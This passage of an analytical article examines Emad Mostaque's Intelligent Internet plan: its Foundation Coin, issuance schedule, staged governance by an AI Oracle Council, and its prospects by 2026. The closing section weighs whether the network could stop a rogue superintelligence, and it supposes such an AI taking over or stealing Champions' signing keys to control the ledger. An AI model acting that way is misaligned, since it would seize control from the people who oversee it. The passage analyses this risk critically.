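3. Let people and agents work together on large projects without needing an institution's permission.
4. Build all of this on clean, openly licensed data that anyone can audit.

The company had already released early versions of the last three parts: II-Agent, Common Ground and its datasets. It had not yet released the currency, which was supposed to pay for everything else. In Coconote's *Intelligent Internet Vision and AI Disruption*, a transcript of a Moonshots episode, Mostaque compares the currency to the Tesla Roadster, an expensive car whose sales would fund the rest of Tesla's plan. *Moonshots EP 184* (2025), a summary of the same conversation, dates the episode to the day Intelligent Internet's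 plan came out.

Mostaque expected critics to object that the governance wouldn't scale, that people would game the agents and that the big companies were too powerful. He answered that people had said the same about private rockets and electric cars. They had, but they had also said it about many ventures that failed. The whitepaper gives a fuller answer.

### How a Foundation Coin comes into existence

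Mostaque calls the currency the Foundation Coin. Its ledger software would start as a modified copy of Bitcoin's, but only licensed operators called National Champions could create coins. Each Champion would run a large computing cluster and serve AI to the people of one jurisdiction. The network would launch with twelve Champions.

Suppose that one of the twelve is in Kenya, and its computers spend the morning answering Kenyans' medical questions. Answering users' requests is one of four kinds of work that would count at launch. The others are training open models, cleaning public datasets and coordinating teams of agents. Under the rule that Mostaque calls Proof-of-Benefit, the work would turn into coins as follows:

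1. The Champion issues a receipt that records who did the work, when, what kind of work it was and how well it scored on an automatic test. The receipt also contains a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
2. The Champions take turns proposing blocks, the batches of transactions that make up the ledger. The Champion whose turn it is puts the pending payments and exactly one receipt into a block.
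3. The other Champions check the block and sign it. Each has put down a deposit, called its stake, and the signers must hold at least two-thirds of the total.
4. The network checks a random sample of the files behind the fingerprint, so that nobody can submit a code with nothing behind it.
5. The block becomes final, and the ledger creates 50 new coins.

If all the stakes were equal, eight of the twelve Champions would have to sign. A Champion that suspected fraud could dispute a receipt afterwards. The Kenyan Champion would then have to hand over its files, and AI agents called Sentinels would rerun the test. If they confirmed the fraud, the ledger would destroy the reward and the Kenyan Champion would forfeit part of its stake.

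The reward is the same for every block, however much work the receipt covers. A receipt must include a quality score but need not state the amount of work, so ten good answers could earn as much as ten million. A Champion would therefore have reason to do only enough work to have a receipt ready for its turn. Mostaque also requires each Champion to give every citizen a minimum amount of AI each day, and that quota would probably do more for the public than the coin reward.

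The Master Plan describes a coin as a receipt for work already done, which is more accurate than Mostaque's description of every coin as "collateralized" by computing. A lender can seize collateral, but nobody can recover computing that has already been used to answer medical questions.

Each jurisdiction would also have a local currency, partly backed by a reserve of Foundation Coins. Mostaque said on Moonshots that people would receive this currency simply for being human. Labenz called Mostaque's economic proposals "underdog ideas" when introducing another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, but said they were no crazier than the original idea of using shells as money.

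### How quickly the coins would appear

The first 210,000 blocks would create 50 coins each, or 10.5 million of the planned 21 million. The next 210,000 would create 25 each, or 5.25 million, and the reward would keep halving as the total approached the limit.

In Mostaque's plan, the reward halves after every two "epochs" of 105,000 blocks each. That is 210,000 blocks, the same interval as Bitcoin's, although he wrote that the reward "halves twice as fast." Halving after every epoch wouldn't work, because the coins would add up to only 10.5 million. The reward could halve faster than Bitcoin's only if blocks came more often, and he didn't set a time between blocks.

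He wrote that slightly more than 99% of the coins would exist about twelve years after launch. Reaching 99% takes about 1.41 million blocks, which implies a block roughly every four and a half minutes.

| Time between blocks | Reward halves every | 99% of coins exist after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (Bitcoin's average) | 4 years | 27 years |
| 5 minutes | 2 years | 13 years |
| 4.5 minutes | 22 months | 12 years |
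| 1 second | 2.4 days | 16 days |

The last row matters because Mostaque wants a ledger fast enough for AI agents that constantly pay each other. He said on Moonshots that it would handle 100,000 transactions a second. Bitcoin keeps its blocks about ten minutes apart by adjusting the difficulty of its puzzle. The new ledger has no puzzle, so it would need another rule to slow the blocks down, and the fast payments would have to happen elsewhere. This looks fixable because the design includes a separate ledger for each Champion that could take those payments.

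Mostaque wanted a fast schedule so that broad ownership could form early. But at four and a half minutes a block, the network would issue half of all its coins in the first 22 months, and nearly all of them would go to Champions. If the original twelve Champions shared the rewards equally, each would receive 875,000 coins, less the treasury's share. Ownership would become broad only if they then sold or gave away most of their coins.

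### Where the money would go

Part of every block reward and transaction fee would go into a treasury. The treasury would destroy some of these coins to offset the new supply and give out the rest as grants for public datasets, model training, infrastructure and open-source tools. Mostaque left both percentages open.

Mostaque promised more in the Moonshots interview than the whitepaper requires. According to Coconote's transcript, he said 100% of coin sales would pay for public computing, including supercomputers for cancer, autism, multiple sclerosis and longevity. Under the whitepaper, a Champion could sell its coins and spend the money on something else.

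He may have meant only the coins that his own company sold, since he spoke of "the national champions and ourselves" mining them. But he said in the same interview that the Champions would be the only miners. Taken literally, the promise would send the money from every coin sale to a cancer supercomputer, leaving the Champions short of money too. They would have to run thousands of chips and give free AI to a whole population while paying for electricity from fees, grants or outside investment.

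By 2026 Mostaque was talking more about shares than coins. In a May interview, *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), he said he had changed his mind completely over the previous six months because every country now wanted its own AI. He now called the operators "state champions". Each would start as a company valued at $1, raise money first from local people and then from multinationals, and later list on a stock market. According to the summary of a July interview, *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it* (2026), he was exploring giving 1% of the British company each year to children born in the country.

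Selling shares is a more familiar way to pay for computers than creating a currency. But Mostaque also told Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risks of AI, that every citizen would own the equity. In the interview, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, which probably dates from spring 2026, Shapira didn't ask how that would work with outside investors. Once multinationals had bought in and the shares traded on an exchange, citizens could end up as minority owners. Mostaque had not abandoned the coin, which he said Champions could mine and sell "just like Bitcoin", but he said of the whole cryptocurrency side, "who knows if we'll get there".

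### Who would be in charge

The whitepaper hands over control in five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Who is mainly in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The founders publish the code and a test network launches | The founders |
| 1 | The test network opens to the public and elects AI agents to monitor it | Apparently still the founders |
| 2 | The real ledger launches | Twelve Champions, with the founding Champions controlling the treasury |
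| 3 | An Oracle Council takes over the network's settings and supervises the treasury | Fifteen AI agents, with humans signing their decisions |
| 4 | The network expands toward one Champion per nation | A larger Council and many more Champions |

The Oracle Council would decide, for example, which kinds of work count as a public benefit. Each of its fifteen seats would belong to an AI agent that directs a small team of other agents. The agents would test each proposal, simulate its economic effects and publish a vote. A proposal would pass with ten votes and take effect 30 days later.

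"Human overseers" would sign the final transaction, but Mostaque didn't explain who would choose them or whether they could refuse to sign. He also didn't require the agents to use different models. If all fifteen ran the same model on the same evidence, ten matching votes would provide little more assurance than one.

The monitoring agents would approve new Champions, investigate fraud and hold a key that can stop the ledger in an emergency. The network would replace them every six months in an election weighted by stake. Since the Champions put up the stake, they would elect the agents meant to monitor them.

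Mostaque's later *Common Wealth* (2026), a website that presents four of his papers, makes a good argument against this kind of arrangement. It warns about a "benevolent sovereign", a machine that rules better than people could and so takes rule-making away from them. The Council decides what counts as a benefit, and therefore what people can earn new money for. That is much more than adjusting technical settings, though Mostaque could reply that the Council does only that and that humans sign its decisions.

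### Is this decentralized?

By July 2025, Mostaque had moved even further from his March 2024 slogan. On Moonshots, he said AI agents didn't need a decentralized network, only a "credibly neutral" one, meaning one whose operator can't quietly favor anyone. He suggested that people who wanted full decentralization could use Bitcoin.

Twelve independent Champions would still be less centralized than one company, because no single owner could change the rules. But a user in Kenya would have only one licensed supplier. That user could run the open models at home instead, so the Champion wouldn't have a complete monopoly.

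Few organizations could afford to become a Champion. Each would need a large cluster and a direct ten-gigabit-per-second connection to every other Champion on three separate physical routes. Twelve Champions would need 66 such connections, and one Champion for each of the 193 members of the United Nations would require 18,528. Mostaque said every country will buy top-level chips anyway. He may be right, but the connections would still be a serious obstacle for a poor country. The final phase probably needs a different network design.

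The whitepaper also leaves many numbers undecided, including the size of the stake and how much of it a cheat would lose, so the network's security is hard to judge. If a fake receipt earned 50 coins and the network caught one in ten, cheating would be profitable on average unless the penalty was more than 450 coins. A Champion that lost its license would also lose its future rewards, which would deter cheating strongly in the early years but less as the reward shrank. Leaving numbers open is normal in a first draft, and Mostaque promised to set several of them before launch. He also set the stake in Foundation Coins without explaining where the first twelve Champions would get coins before the first block.

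Benefit is hard to measure. A Sentinel can rerun a medical model and confirm that its answer meets the required score, but it can't tell whether the answer helped anybody. The user may not even be a real person, because basic accounts don't require an identity check. Mostaque limits what a basic account can use, which restricts how much fake users can consume but doesn't show which users are real.

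None of the phases has a date, and no event requires the founding Champions to give up the treasury. The closest thing to a deadline is Mostaque's non-binding remark on Moonshots that the company would build for 18 months and then "let the community decide", which would put the handover in about January 2027.

Handing over control in stages makes sense because somebody has to repair the early mistakes, and new members may not agree on how. The planned rules are public, so people could see if the founders broke them. If the founders refused to give up control, others could start a new network with the open code, but they would need their own computers and Champions, which are the expensive part.

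### Could the network stop a rogue superintelligence?

Mostaque puts the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 50%. When Shapira asked what the chance would be if everyone supported the plan, Mostaque found it hard to imagine less than 30 or 40%.

Shapira thought the main danger would remain, because even a democratic network would contain an extremely powerful AI that might be one command away from going rogue. Mostaque answered with a comparison to Bitcoin, which an attacker can disrupt only with about as much computing power as the rest of the network. He argued that if everyone had an agent, and the agents differed, a rogue AI would probably have to overcome their combined computing power to do lasting damage.

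Shapira objected that the AI could ignore all this and take over the world. Mostaque said the question was whether humans and AIs working together would be more robust than a single AI that copies itself. Shapira reminded him that he had agreed the AI would be vastly more capable than humans. Mostaque said that an AI trained openly on ethics might get there first, and that there was now little anyone could do about the others. He conceded that his own system could go rogue too, though he thought openness made this less likely.

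Shapira's argument is stronger. Computing power protects Bitcoin because, under Bitcoin's rules, it determines which version of the ledger is accepted, and no such rule protects a power grid. Computing power wouldn't protect Mostaque's ledger either, because that ledger relies on signatures from holders of two-thirds of the stake. An attacker could steal the signing keys of eight Champions, and a superintelligence might be very good at that. Mostaque also said earlier in the interview that superintelligence wouldn't need huge amounts of computing, so he can't easily rely on computing power as a barrier.

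He also argued, more modestly, that governments and ordinary people have no AI of their own that works for them, and that giving them one would improve the odds. This is more plausible, since well-advised governments might respond earlier and better, but it doesn't require a coin or a ledger.

### What existed by late 2026

Mostaque said of the coin on Moonshots in July 2025 that "we've been mining it", though he may have been referring to a private test. In April 2026, OYM Research found neither the coin nor a blockchain for it, but counted nine models and 20 datasets that the company had released. As of May, the company's blog had no post about a test network, a coin or a Champion. That month Mostaque promised to announce a series of state champions within a few months, and in July he still described the British one as a proposal.

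No report of a launch has appeared since then. A small test network could be running without press coverage, but a public coin or a national AI company would be hard to miss. The project doesn't seem to have completed Phase 0 of the whitepaper's schedule.

The company has been much more productive with software. Mostaque said in July 2025 that about 40 people were working on it, nearly all of them former Stability colleagues. Later outside estimates put the company's staff at less than half that number. He also said that its medical model scored 48% on HealthBench, up from the 40% reported for the May version. After the whitepaper, the company released two small search models and, in December 2025, a tool for searching scientific papers.

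By spring 2026, Intelligent Internet had released II-Agent V1, the first version it considered ready for everyday work. The company reported scores of 61.8% on Terminal Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and 45.1% on SWE Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software. It then released Common Ground Core, which coordinates several agents, and Factory, which turns a one-sentence idea into a video production. It also introduced Logos, an experimental reasoning system, and used it to produce papers on Einstein's theory of relativity.
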